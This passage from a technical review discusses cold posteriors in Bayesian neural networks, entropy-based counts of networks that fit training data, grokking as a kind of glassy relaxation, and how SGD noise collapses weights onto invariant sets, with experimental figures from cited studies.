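Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built augmentation into models with a valid likelihood, and the cold posterior effect persisted. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) uses theory and experiments to support a narrower claim, that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the error augmentation introduces.

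### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison blames the likelihood for a different reason. The creators of CIFAR-10 left out ambiguous images, so its labels are unusually reliable. Suppose S people label an image independently and it enters the data set only if they all agree. If a network assigns probability p to a label, the probability that all S people choose that label is p^S. The correct likelihood is therefore the usual one raised to the power S, which corresponds to T = 1/S.

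Aitchison's model also answers an earlier objection. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) had argued that cooling is reasonable if the model is wrong, and that it amounts to using a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that the probabilities under that likelihood don't add up to 1. For example, with two classes at 0.8 and 0.2 and T = 1/3, they become 0.512 and 0.008. One could assign the missing 0.48 to an extra outcome, but Wenzel and colleagues considered it un-Bayesian to invent an outcome that never happens. In Aitchison's model that outcome does happen, because 0.48 is the probability that three people don't all agree and the image is left out.

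The agreement between T and 1/S is only approximate in practice, since nobody knows which images were rejected. Aitchison tested the idea in three ways:

- **Galaxy photographs.** About 50 volunteers had classified each image. As the temperature fell, test error changed by a factor of about three on images with the most agreement, but by only about 20% on a random selection.
- **Fifty labels per image.** Training on about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images nearly removed the effect.
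- **Wrong labels.** Adding random errors to the labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it.

The galaxy experiment is the strongest evidence, although images that people agree on may also be easier to classify. The second test is less informative, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger whether or not curation caused the problem. Aitchison acknowledges that this is similar to tempering. The third test has a similar weakness, because fitting wrong labels more closely does harm, whatever made a closer fit useful before.

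Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, reach a related conclusion without modelling the labellers. They argue that common priors imply far more label noise than clean benchmarks contain, and that cooling corrects this mismatch. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) argues that tempering does more than correct this mismatch, and that the best temperature also depends on the particular weights of the network.

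### The prior

The entropy of a solution depends on the prior, so a poor prior can make the wrong solutions numerous. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks at random from their prior. A typical network gave high probability to the same few classes for nearly every image. The most numerous functions under this prior therefore barely depend on the input, and entropy pulls the posterior towards them.

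In simpler fully connected networks, the best temperature also fell as the networks became deeper or wider. The entropy explanation predicts this if extra weights increase the volume of poor solutions faster than they improve the fit. But changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect in ResNet-20.

Izmailov and colleagues found little wrong with Gaussian priors. On images and film reviews, sampling at T = 1 did better than SGD at every prior variance they tried, though a very small variance hurt performance. A prior with heavier tails, which allows occasional large weights, raised accuracy on the film reviews only from 86.6% to 86.9%. The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites other work in which heavier-tailed priors weakened the cold posterior effect, and concludes that the effect still lacked a complete explanation.

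More recent work also suggests that the best temperature may depend on the prior. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied agents that learn to play simple video games by estimating the value of each action, and again found better performance at lower temperatures. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) calculates the best temperature exactly for a simple model that generates data. By one measure of the error in the generated distribution, the best temperature is above 1 when the prior is weak and below 1 when it is strong. The same shift appeared in a neural network that generates data. This fits Baldock and Marzari's result, in which a very wide prior went with a best temperature at or above 1.

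### Underfitting

By 2021 it was clear that more than one of the explanations could be correct. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) showed that each of the three causes in its title could produce the effect on its own, and concluded that a simple fix was unlikely.

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, identifies underfitting as what these causes have in common. A wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior at T = 1 fits the training data too loosely. The Gibbs formula implies nearly the same thing. Lowering T in the tempered posterior always lowers the average training loss, unless every network has the same loss, so if it also improves predictions, the fit at T = 1 was too loose. In terms of free energy, the posterior gave too much weight to the many poor solutions.

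The thesis also shows that every tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for some other combination of likelihood and prior. So T = 1 is special only if the original likelihood and prior were right.

Approximate sampling can cause the same problem. Izmailov and colleagues note that minibatch noise and finite steps can spread the samples too widely, and cooling may compensate. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) demonstrates a similar error in a common approximation that treats all the weights as independent. In its Gaussian examples, a suitable temperature below 1 recovers the predictions of the exact posterior.

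Statisticians often move the temperature the other way, setting T above 1 to weaken the likelihood and protect against a wrong model. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) still describes the choice of temperature as an open question. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the disagreement to different goals. Deep learning researchers mostly want accurate predictions from the averaged networks, while statisticians want a posterior that remains useful when the model is wrong.

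The best temperature also depends on the test data. In the solvable model of *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles* (2026), the best temperature rises as the test data become less like the training data. But in Izmailov and colleagues' experiment with noisy digits, a much lower temperature was better.

With enough data, the choice of temperature should stop mattering. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the posterior has concentrated, changing the temperature has no meaningful effect on predictions. Large networks can be far from that point even with tens of thousands of examples. In the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues, most individual weights varied about as much as under the prior, so the data had barely narrowed them down.

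## Counting the solutions that fit the training data

If two kinds of solution fit the training data equally well, they have the same energy, and only entropy determines which is more probable at equilibrium. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how well most networks that fit a training set perform on new data. Since all these networks fit, "good" and "poor" here refer to test accuracy. According to the volume hypothesis, good networks occupy most of the region of parameter space that fits the training data, so training needs no special preference for them to find one.

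### Guess and check

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis by repeatedly drawing all of a network's weights at random until it got every training example right. With few training examples, this guess-and-check method reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guess and check to SGD's starting weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With each method they collected 2,000 networks that labelled all 16 images correctly. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang et al. did, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess and check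 hardly changed.

Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes the size of such a network's outputs but not the labels it predicts, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check. It does affect SGD, because large starting weights give large outputs, and once the labels are right the loss is already so low that the gradients almost vanish. SGD then stops soon after it first fits the data.

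Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. In almost all cases this improved test accuracy, although the networks already fitted every training example. Improvement was possible because SGD can still lower the cross-entropy loss of a network with no training errors by making its correct answers more confident. The two groups of networks therefore had the same number of training errors but different training losses.

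Wider networks did better with SGD but mostly not with guess and check. A random network's chance of fitting the data did not depend on its width. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and no better with SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

Guess and check works only for tiny training sets. Guessing by coin toss gets all 16 yes-or-no labels right once in 65,536 tries on average. With ten classes and 30 images, random labels would all be right once in 10³⁰ tries. Random networks don't produce labels in the same way as random guessing, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

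### Wang-Landau sampling

Wang-Landau sampling is a method from physics for counting states that are too rare to find by guessing. It estimates the density of states, the number of states a system has at each energy. For a network with discrete weights, it can instead estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The logarithm of g is the entropy.

An ordinary random walk through weight space spends nearly all its time among the most common networks. Wang-Landau sampling corrects this by making the walk less likely to return to a kind of network each time it visits that kind. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1:

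1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a factor f to 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights at random and calculate A and Q for the new network.
3. Accept the new network with probability g(old)/g(new), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair by f, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.
5. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, reset the counts, replace f with its square root and continue.
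6. Stop when f is so close to 1 that further visits barely change the estimates.

Suppose 1,000 networks have one test accuracy and a single network has another. At first the walk stays almost entirely among the 1,000. Once it has made seven more visits to them than to the single network, the estimate for their accuracy is about 1,100 times as large as the estimate for the other. Step 3 then makes moves back to the 1,000 about 1,100 times less likely, which roughly cancels their advantage in numbers. Once the walk visits both accuracies equally often, the estimates must be roughly proportional to the true numbers of networks, and smaller values of f make them more precise.

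The procedure involves no temperature. If g covers the whole range of training errors, multiplying it by a Gibbs factor gives the probabilities at any temperature. The walk can measure solutions, but it is not a fair way to train a network because it uses the test labels.

### Binary networks with up to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues used networks with one or two convolutional layers and about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) from 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among ten classes.

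To make the calculation feasible, the researchers counted only networks with at most five training errors whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range around the peak they had found in trial runs. Four or six walks covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest calculation still took 645 hours. The researchers would have missed a separate peak outside this range.

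Among networks with no training errors, the number of networks at each test accuracy falls steeply on both sides of the peak, so a network drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. The table compares this typical accuracy with the averages for trained networks, using the smallest of the three architectures.

| Data | Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
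|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With 30 training images, most networks that fit are poor, and gradient descent finds rare good ones. On MNIST, its lead falls from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the training set grows, because typical networks that fit more data are better and vary less.

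The trend is clearest between 30 and 300 images, where the gap shrank for every architecture, data set and training method. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in five of six comparisons for full-batch gradient descent but in only three of six for SGD. At 600 images, trained networks were still ahead by at least five points in every case.

The trend also depends on the measure. On MNIST, the typical network in the table made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent when there were 30 images and 2.2 times as many when there were 600, so the advantage of gradient descent grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

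In 16 of the 18 combinations of architecture, data set and number of images, SGD had lower average test accuracy than full-batch training, and so was closer to the typical network. This would be expected if minibatch noise moved training toward the more numerous solutions.

But this evidence is weak. The SGD results varied widely, by ±8.0 points for the smallest network on 300 MNIST images. The experiment also used only one batch size for each number of images and the same learning rate throughout, so it can't show whether more noise brings the test accuracy closer to the peak. Noise could also lower test accuracy in other ways, for example by leaving training less complete after the same number of passes.

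### Why numerous solutions might be good

Pakman and colleagues see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. A random network is therefore much more likely to compute a simple function.

Suppose a random network computes exactly the right function with probability p. Guess and check then needs at most 1/p tries on average, so it effectively chooses among about 1/p candidates. As in the count for the binary perceptron, a poor candidate's chance of fitting all the examples falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed to rule out the poor candidates grows only as ln(1/p). If p is 10⁻³⁰, for example, about 690 examples are enough to make it unlikely that any candidate with more than 10% error fits them all.

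The same argument explains why the most numerous solutions can be poor when data are scarce. With 30 examples, a candidate with 10% error has a 4% chance of fitting them all, and there may be an enormous number of such candidates. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks as an open question.

### The high-entropy advantage

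In other counts, typical networks did better than trained ones. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used Wang-Landau sampling on small networks that learned to separate two interlocking spirals from 40 points. Networks trained with full-batch gradients scored 71% to 78% on test points, while the volume-weighted average over all networks with the same training loss was 83% to 87%.

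Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to larger networks and several kinds of data. They treated the weights as moving particles and applied a force that pushed them away from combinations of training loss and test accuracy they had already visited. This version of Wang-Landau sampling moves all the weights at each step, so it suits networks with continuous weights. They kept the volumes finite by confining each weight to a range that narrows as the network gets wider.

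One of their networks had 362 weights and learned from 250 MNIST images. At a training loss of 0.04, the most numerous networks had a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for networks trained with SGD, even though the researchers had tuned SGD's learning rate and batch size. The most numerous networks also did better than SGD at predicting house prices and, with 43,604 weights, at distinguishing deer from frogs. At predicting a property of polymers, they were only slightly better than SGD or about equal.

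The advantage shrank as the networks got wider. In a regression task with 250 training points, it disappeared in a network with 1,000 units per layer and about a million weights.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that these results differ from those of Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 images, because of the amount of data. But data size alone can't explain the conflicting MNIST results. With 250 images, Yang and colleagues found that typical networks beat SGD by about 8 points, while with 300 images, Pakman and colleagues found that typical networks trailed SGD by 7 to 15 points, depending on the architecture.

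The networks differed in several other ways. Yang and colleagues had about 0.7 images per weight, while Pakman and colleagues, with 300 images, had at most 0.004. Yang and colleagues also used continuous weights.

Another possible cause is that the two groups compared different sets of networks. Pakman and colleagues counted all the networks with no training errors, whatever their loss. Yang and colleagues compared networks with the same loss, and in their MNIST network the typical test accuracy kept rising as the training loss fell from about 0.37 to 0.02. Networks that only just get every label right may therefore lower the average test accuracy in a count based on errors. Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD improves networks that already fit the training data is consistent with this. Counting one set of networks both by errors and by loss would show how much this difference matters.

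### Grokking

In some networks, test accuracy jumps long after the network has fit its training data. This late jump is called grokking. Researchers first reported it in transformers that learned arithmetic with remainders, where training accuracy quickly approached 100% while test accuracy stayed low for a long time.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) used Wang-Landau sampling in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* to find out whether the networks that generalise are rare. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 4,489 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 66. In three separate tasks, the network had to give the remainder after dividing x + y, x² + y or x³ + xy² + y by 67.

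The first two tasks showed grokking. In both, the most numerous networks at low training loss did much better on the test pairs than the networks that training first reached. The researchers found no dip in entropy on the way from memorising to generalising. Networks never learned the third task through training, and the most numerous networks that fitted its training pairs did not generalise either. A few reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for random guesses.

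Grokking has been compared to the slow relaxation of a glass. A liquid that cools quickly can solidify in a disordered arrangement before its molecules find a more stable one. They then move toward the stable arrangement very slowly. On this account, training similarly lowers the loss so quickly that the network memorises the examples. The gradients are then small, and the weights drift slowly toward settings that generalise, which are more numerous than those that memorise.

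In a second experiment that supports this comparison, the researchers held the overall size of the weights fixed. Grokking largely disappeared, and training closely followed the most numerous networks as the loss fell. They also built an optimiser that adds random motion and pushes the network away from losses it has already visited. On an addition task, test accuracy rose with almost no delay after training accuracy, but the network still took about 2,000 steps to generalise, roughly as many as with ordinary training.

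The evidence against a barrier is less conclusive than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They described each network only by its training loss and test accuracy. Two networks can be close on both measures but far apart in weight space, so a barrier between them might not show up in those measures. The ordinary training also used all the examples at every step and gradually shrank the weights. Without minibatch noise, the drift toward the more numerous solutions was not the random relaxation of a system at a fixed temperature.

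In a follow-up by the same group, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of glassy behaviour during training. On the x² + y task, the distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell by about a factor of 100 during the first 100 epochs and kept falling. They also copied networks at different points in training and gave each copy slightly different noise. Copies made later stayed more alike, as expected in an ageing glass.

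They then tried to speed up the relaxation. Whenever the weights moved along a nearly straight path, the program randomly exchanged about 1% of the weights within a layer. The networks generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training. Adding large random kicks to the weights also shortened the delay. Noise clearly helps here, but these results don't show whether it speeds up a slow drift or carries the network over a barrier.

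Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a barrier delays grokking. They trained a linear network of 170 weights, with a penalty on large weights, on data with two features to learn. From random starting weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a metastable state that contained only one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs.

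They then varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the inverse of the minibatch noise level, as it should if noise has to carry the weights over a barrier. The barrier they inferred was 50 times as high as the lowest one on the loss surface. They attribute the difference to the other directions in weight space, but in the standard formula the widths of those directions only multiply the escape time by a constant, which doesn't change the inferred height. The unknown conversion from noise level to temperature could also explain the difference.

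The experiment shows that a barrier can cause a long delay followed by a sudden improvement. But the researchers deliberately placed the network behind the barrier, and a linear network, unlike a transformer, cannot memorise these data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a barrier delays the transformers.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a gradual change or a phase transition, as researchers often describe it. They trained transformers on addition with 13 primes in place of 67, and varied the share of pairs in the training set. The larger the prime, the more sharply the internal structure of the trained networks changed at a training share of about 0.4. A statistical comparison favoured a phase transition over a gradual change, but the results did not settle whether the transition is first-order.

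This does not directly contradict the glass account. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and examined networks late in training, while Zhang and colleagues fixed the amount of data and followed the change from memorising to generalising. The final solution could change sharply with the amount of data even if each network reaches it slowly.

### When noise helps and when it hurts

When two kinds of solution have the same training loss, the temperature does not affect their odds at equilibrium, though more noise can bring a network to the more numerous kind sooner.

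Yang and colleagues came close to testing this. They simulated their MNIST network with random motion at a temperature of 0.005, without the Wang-Landau force. Its training loss settled near 0.04, while its test accuracy slowly rose toward 76%, the accuracy of the most numerous networks. The loss was still falling slightly, so they also looked at only the moments when it was between 0.040 and 0.041, and the test accuracy still rose. In that network, entropy favoured good solutions and random motion helped to find them.

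In the binary networks with 30 MNIST images, the same process would lower test accuracy from about 59% to about 29% if noise moved a trained network freely among all the networks with no training errors. A run that stopped before reaching equilibrium would do better on new data. With 600 images, the expected fall is smaller, from about 89% to 75%. These figures come from the counts, since Pakman and colleagues did not run trained networks to equilibrium.

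In the arithmetic task that the transformer never learned, training until equilibrium would not help, because the most common kinds of network that fit the training pairs fail on new pairs.

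## Weights that gradient noise drives to zero

Strong noise can also favour a single poor solution over better ones. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved a small network in which this happens. The network multiplies its input x by two weights, u and w, so it predicts uwx, and its loss on an example with label y is (uwx − y)². Above a critical minibatch noise level, SGD drives both weights to zero. The network then outputs zero for every input, although other weights would give a lower loss.

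### The law of balance

Only the product v = uw affects the prediction, so the best solutions form a curve along which the loss is constant.

Where on this curve training ends depends on the noise. Let g be the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to v. An SGD step with learning rate η changes u to u − ηgw and w to w − ηgu. Squaring both and subtracting gives

new value of u² − w² = (1 − η²g²) × old value.

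The terms proportional to η cancel. With very small steps the η² term is negligible, so gradient descent conserves u² − w². For example, if the best product is 1, a run that starts at u = 2 and w = 1 ends at about u = 1.82 and w = 0.55, where u² − w² is still 3.

In SGD, different examples keep giving different gradients even after the average gradient reaches zero. The average of g² therefore stays positive, and u² − w² decays to zero. Suppose x is standard normal and y is x plus noise of variance 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, with one example per batch, the difference halves about every 1,700 steps once the product is close to its best value. Weaker noise slows the decay, but the difference still goes to zero. Ziyin and colleagues call this the law of balance.

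Langevin noise has the opposite effect. It changes u and w independently, so u² and w² change by unrelated amounts and the difference between them spreads without limit. In a simulation of 500 steps, SGD settled at u² = w², while weights with Gaussian noise were still spreading along the curve. These weights have no Gibbs distribution to settle into, because the region around the curve has infinite area.

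Similar results hold for larger networks. Scaling up the weights into a rectifier and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged. SGD balances the gradient noise in these two groups of weights, and their sizes become only roughly equal. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the argument to a broad class of continuous symmetries, which are gradual changes to the weights that leave the loss on every example the same. They prove that, apart from special cases, each such direction has exactly one point where the noise balances, called a noise equilibrium. SGD drifts toward it at a speed proportional to the noise level. In a matrix factorisation experiment, SGD ended close to the predicted equilibrium, while gradient descent from the same starting weights ended an order of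 magnitude away.

The equilibrium can also lie at infinity. If the output doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, noise makes them grow without limit unless training includes weight decay, a penalty on squared weights.

SGD therefore doesn't treat rescaled copies of a solution as equivalent, even though they have the same loss.

### The critical noise level

Once u² = w², a single number describes the two-weight network. Suppose that x and y are positively correlated. If u and w have opposite signs, both shrink to zero, so the network never settles on a product of the wrong sign. If they have the same sign, v = u², and the long-run behaviour of v depends on how it behaves near zero.

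Near zero, a step on one example multiplies both weights by about 1 + 2ηxy. Suppose half the examples have xy = 2.5, the other half have xy = −2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The two factors are then 1.5 and 0.6. Their average is 1.05, so full-batch gradient descent moves the weights away from zero. But in SGD, one step of each kind multiplies the weights by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 steps, a typical run has weights about 0.5% of their original size. The average over all runs still grows, because a few runs draw many more examples of the first kind.

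For small steps, the logarithm of v grows near zero at an average rate of

4(E[xy] − T Var[xy]),

where E is the average over examples. T here is the minibatch noise level, not a temperature. The rate becomes negative above the critical noise level

T_c = E[xy]/Var[xy].

Weight decay of strength γ replaces E[xy] with E[xy] − γ, so it lowers the critical level. If γ exceeds E[xy], the weights vanish even without noise.

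Below T_c, the full stationary distribution depends on five averages over the data. Let m = E[xy], q = E[x²], a = Var[x²] and c = Var[xy], and let b be the covariance of x² and xy. Then, for positive v,

p(v) ∝ v^(m/(2cT) − 3/2) × G(v)^(−1 − m/(4cT)) × exp(−B arctan((av − b)/√D)),

where G(v) = av² − 2bv + c, D = ac − b² and B = (cq − bm)/(2cT√D). Four times G(v) is the variance of the single-example gradient with respect to v. Only the first factor matters near v = 0. Its integral is finite if the exponent is above −1, which again requires T to be below m/c. As T approaches that value, all the probability moves to v = 0.

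For y = kx plus label noise of variance σ², with x standard normal, E[xy] is k and Var[xy] is 2k² + σ². Therefore

T_c = k/(2k² + σ²).

For k = 1, this is 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 at σ = 0, 1 and 2. If the loss had a factor of ½, these values would double. The table below uses the formula for p(v) with k = σ = 1, where the best product is 1.

| Minibatch noise level T | Where the distribution of v peaks |
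|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.72, with a second peak at 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| Above 0.33 | All the probability is at 0 |

The spread of v first grows with the noise, then shrinks to zero as T approaches T_c. Ziyin and colleagues call this fluctuation inversion. It doesn't happen if v is the network's only weight and SGD trains it directly. In this example, the distribution of v always peaks at 1. More noise only thickens its tails, and the expected loss becomes infinite at T = 0.5.

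These critical values come from a continuous-time equation that is reliable only for small learning rates. A batch contains at least one example, so reaching T = 0.33 requires a learning rate of at least 0.33, which is large for this loss. The paper's correction for finite steps replaces Var[xy] with E[x²y²] and lowers the three values to 0.33, 0.25 and 0.14.

Even that correction fails when the labels are perfect (σ = 0). In that case xy = x² is never negative, so no step near zero can shrink equal weights, and they can't become trapped there at any learning rate. The equation is more reliable when the labels are very noisy. At σ = 10, for example, T_c is about 0.0098.

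### A poor solution that entropy does not favour

In this network, stronger noise leads to a solution with higher training loss, which looks like entropy outweighing energy. With k = σ = 1, the loss is 2 at the origin and 1 on the curve of best solutions.

Entropy can't explain the collapse. Raising the temperature of a Gibbs distribution never lowers its entropy, so more noise should spread the weights out, but here it concentrates them at a single point, which has no area.

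Counting functions instead of weights doesn't help much. Among pairs of weights between −10 and 10, those with a product within 0.01 of zero cover about 2.2 times the area of those with a product within 0.01 of 1, so entropy slightly favours useless networks. But most of the area with a product near zero lies along the axes, where one weight is large and the other is tiny, whereas SGD drives both weights to zero.

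The collapse happens because the noise vanishes at the origin. The gradient with respect to each of the weights u and w is proportional to the other weight, so the random changes to both shrink as the weights do. Weights far from zero keep moving, while those close to zero hardly move. Noise of constant size would soon push them away from zero again.

The stationary distribution also differs from a Gibbs distribution in other ways. SGD ends on the two lines where u² = w², while a Gibbs distribution or a Bayesian posterior gives some probability to the rest of the plane. The outcome can also depend on the starting point, since a run that begins at exactly u = w = 0 stays there forever, even below T_c.

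Other work on linear networks also finds that the type of noise matters. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a result by Corlouer and Mace in which training slowed under SGD but not under Langevin dynamics.

### Sets of weights that SGD cannot leave

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found the same mechanism in networks of any size. They define an invariant set as a set of weight settings that SGD never leaves once inside, whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate. Ordinary networks have two common kinds:

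- **Vanished neurons.** If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, along with its bias, every example gives them zero gradient. This holds for any activation function that turns zero into zero.
- **Identical neurons.** If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias, every example changes them in the same way, so they stay identical.

A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each has 200 invariant sets of the first kind and 9,900 of the second. In each set, the network computes only what a smaller network could.

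Whether noise attracts the weights to an invariant set depends on the loss around it. In one dimension, suppose the loss curves downward away from the set, so that gradient descent makes a small distance θ from the set grow at rate μ, and suppose the noise has strength ζθ. The logarithm of θ then changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2, so the weights collapse onto the set if ζ² > 2μ. In SGD, ζ² is proportional to the minibatch noise level.

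Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has two minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With noise of strength ζθ, the stationary distribution for positive θ is proportional to

θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) exp(−θ²/ζ²).

This is a Gibbs distribution at temperature ζ²/2, but with energy θ²/2 − (μ − ζ²) ln θ instead of the loss. (The paper prints a different coefficient for the logarithm.) This energy changes with the noise level, so it can't set a fixed trade-off between loss and entropy. For μ = 1.5, the collapse should begin at ζ = 1.73. In simulations, the weights stayed near the two minima at ζ = 0.1, spread out toward zero at ζ = 1, and ended at the local maximum at ζ = 2.5.

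Collapse is harder when several directions lead away from the set. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, show that noise of equal strength in d such directions adds (d − 2)ζ²/2 to the growth rate of the logarithm of the distance from the set. The noise pulls the weights inward for d = 1, has no net effect for d = 2 and pushes them outward for d = 3 or more, so it can trap them on its own only when d = 1. Two neurons in a large classifier may differ in thousands of weights, so noise alone could merge them only if it were concentrated in a few directions. Otherwise the gradient or weight decay must help.

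### Merged neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two convolutional networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. They replaced the rectifiers with GELU, a smoother activation function, because rectifiers have extra symmetries that could create other invariant sets.

After training, they first removed vanished neurons, whose weights were less than 10% of the largest in the layer. They then grouped neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, again using a 10% threshold, and counted each group as one independent neuron. Several layers contained large groups of neurons that nearly matched in both incoming and outgoing weights, as expected if the neurons had reached an invariant set.

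Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Much of the added width therefore went unused. Randomly replacing some labels in each batch with wrong ones also reduced the number of independent neurons.

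The number of independent neurons changed irregularly with batch size. If only the minibatch noise level mattered, a smaller batch should have acted like a higher learning rate. The researchers suggest that it didn't may be because SGD uses each image once before repeating any, and because training randomly altered the images.

Weight decay is another possible explanation. All these runs used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Over 100,000 steps, these settings shrink a weight that receives no other gradient by a factor of about e⁵ at a learning rate of 0.01, and by e⁵⁰ at 0.1. A higher learning rate could therefore remove more neurons even if noise had no effect. Changing the batch size changes the noise but not this shrinkage, which may be why batch size had a less clear effect. The experiment with wrong labels is better evidence for noise because the learning rate stayed fixed.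 However, wrong labels also weaken the useful gradient that opposes weight decay.

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) presents a theory that covers any mirror symmetry, where reflecting the weights in some plane, for example by swapping two neurons, leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Weights on the plane can't leave it under SGD. Weight decay also favours the plane, because averaging weights off the plane with their reflection moves them onto it and reduces their norm. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, neurons formed blocks with nearly identical activity when training used weight decay, but rarely did so without it.

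Strong gradient noise was enough to drive weights to zero in Ziyin's smaller models. In a linear regression where each coefficient was the product of two weights, higher learning rates set more coefficients to zero, even without weight decay. This never happened with ordinary coefficients. In matrix factorisation, strong gradient noise similarly produced simpler solutions, but not when an extra connection removed the symmetry.

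Ramachandran and Sra modelled the collapse as a series of separate steps in which groups of neurons merge. In the model, each merger appears as a peak in the variation between training runs. They report such peaks in small classifiers and in a transformer that learned arithmetic with remainders. They also give conditions for collapse under Adam and AdamW, two optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. With AdamW, they too found that weight decay helped merge neurons.

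### Effects on test error

Collapse raises the training loss but can lower the test error, because the components that vanish may be mostly noise. Chen and colleagues show this in a two-layer linear network that learns from a simpler teacher with noisy outputs. Under their assumptions about the starting weights and the noise, each component of the data evolves separately. A component of strength s vanishes if

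s < ηζ²/2,

where ζ is now the amplitude of the gradient noise.

Lowering the learning rate reduces this threshold, so some suppressed components start to grow again. Those that training had pushed closest to zero take longest to recover. A long period at a high learning rate therefore makes the network learn mostly the strong components.

In their simulation, the teacher had eight components with strengths between 0.5 and 1, and the student could represent 64. After 50,000 steps at a high learning rate and 10,000 at a tenth of that rate, students trained with more gradient noise had lower test loss.

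The researchers tested for a similar effect in the image classifiers. They trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the networks that spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons when the rate fell and reached higher test accuracy afterwards. The results are averages over eight runs.

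This fits the idea that collapse reduces overfitting, but other changes during the extra training could also have raised the accuracy. A better test would prevent the neurons from merging and keep the rest of the training the same.

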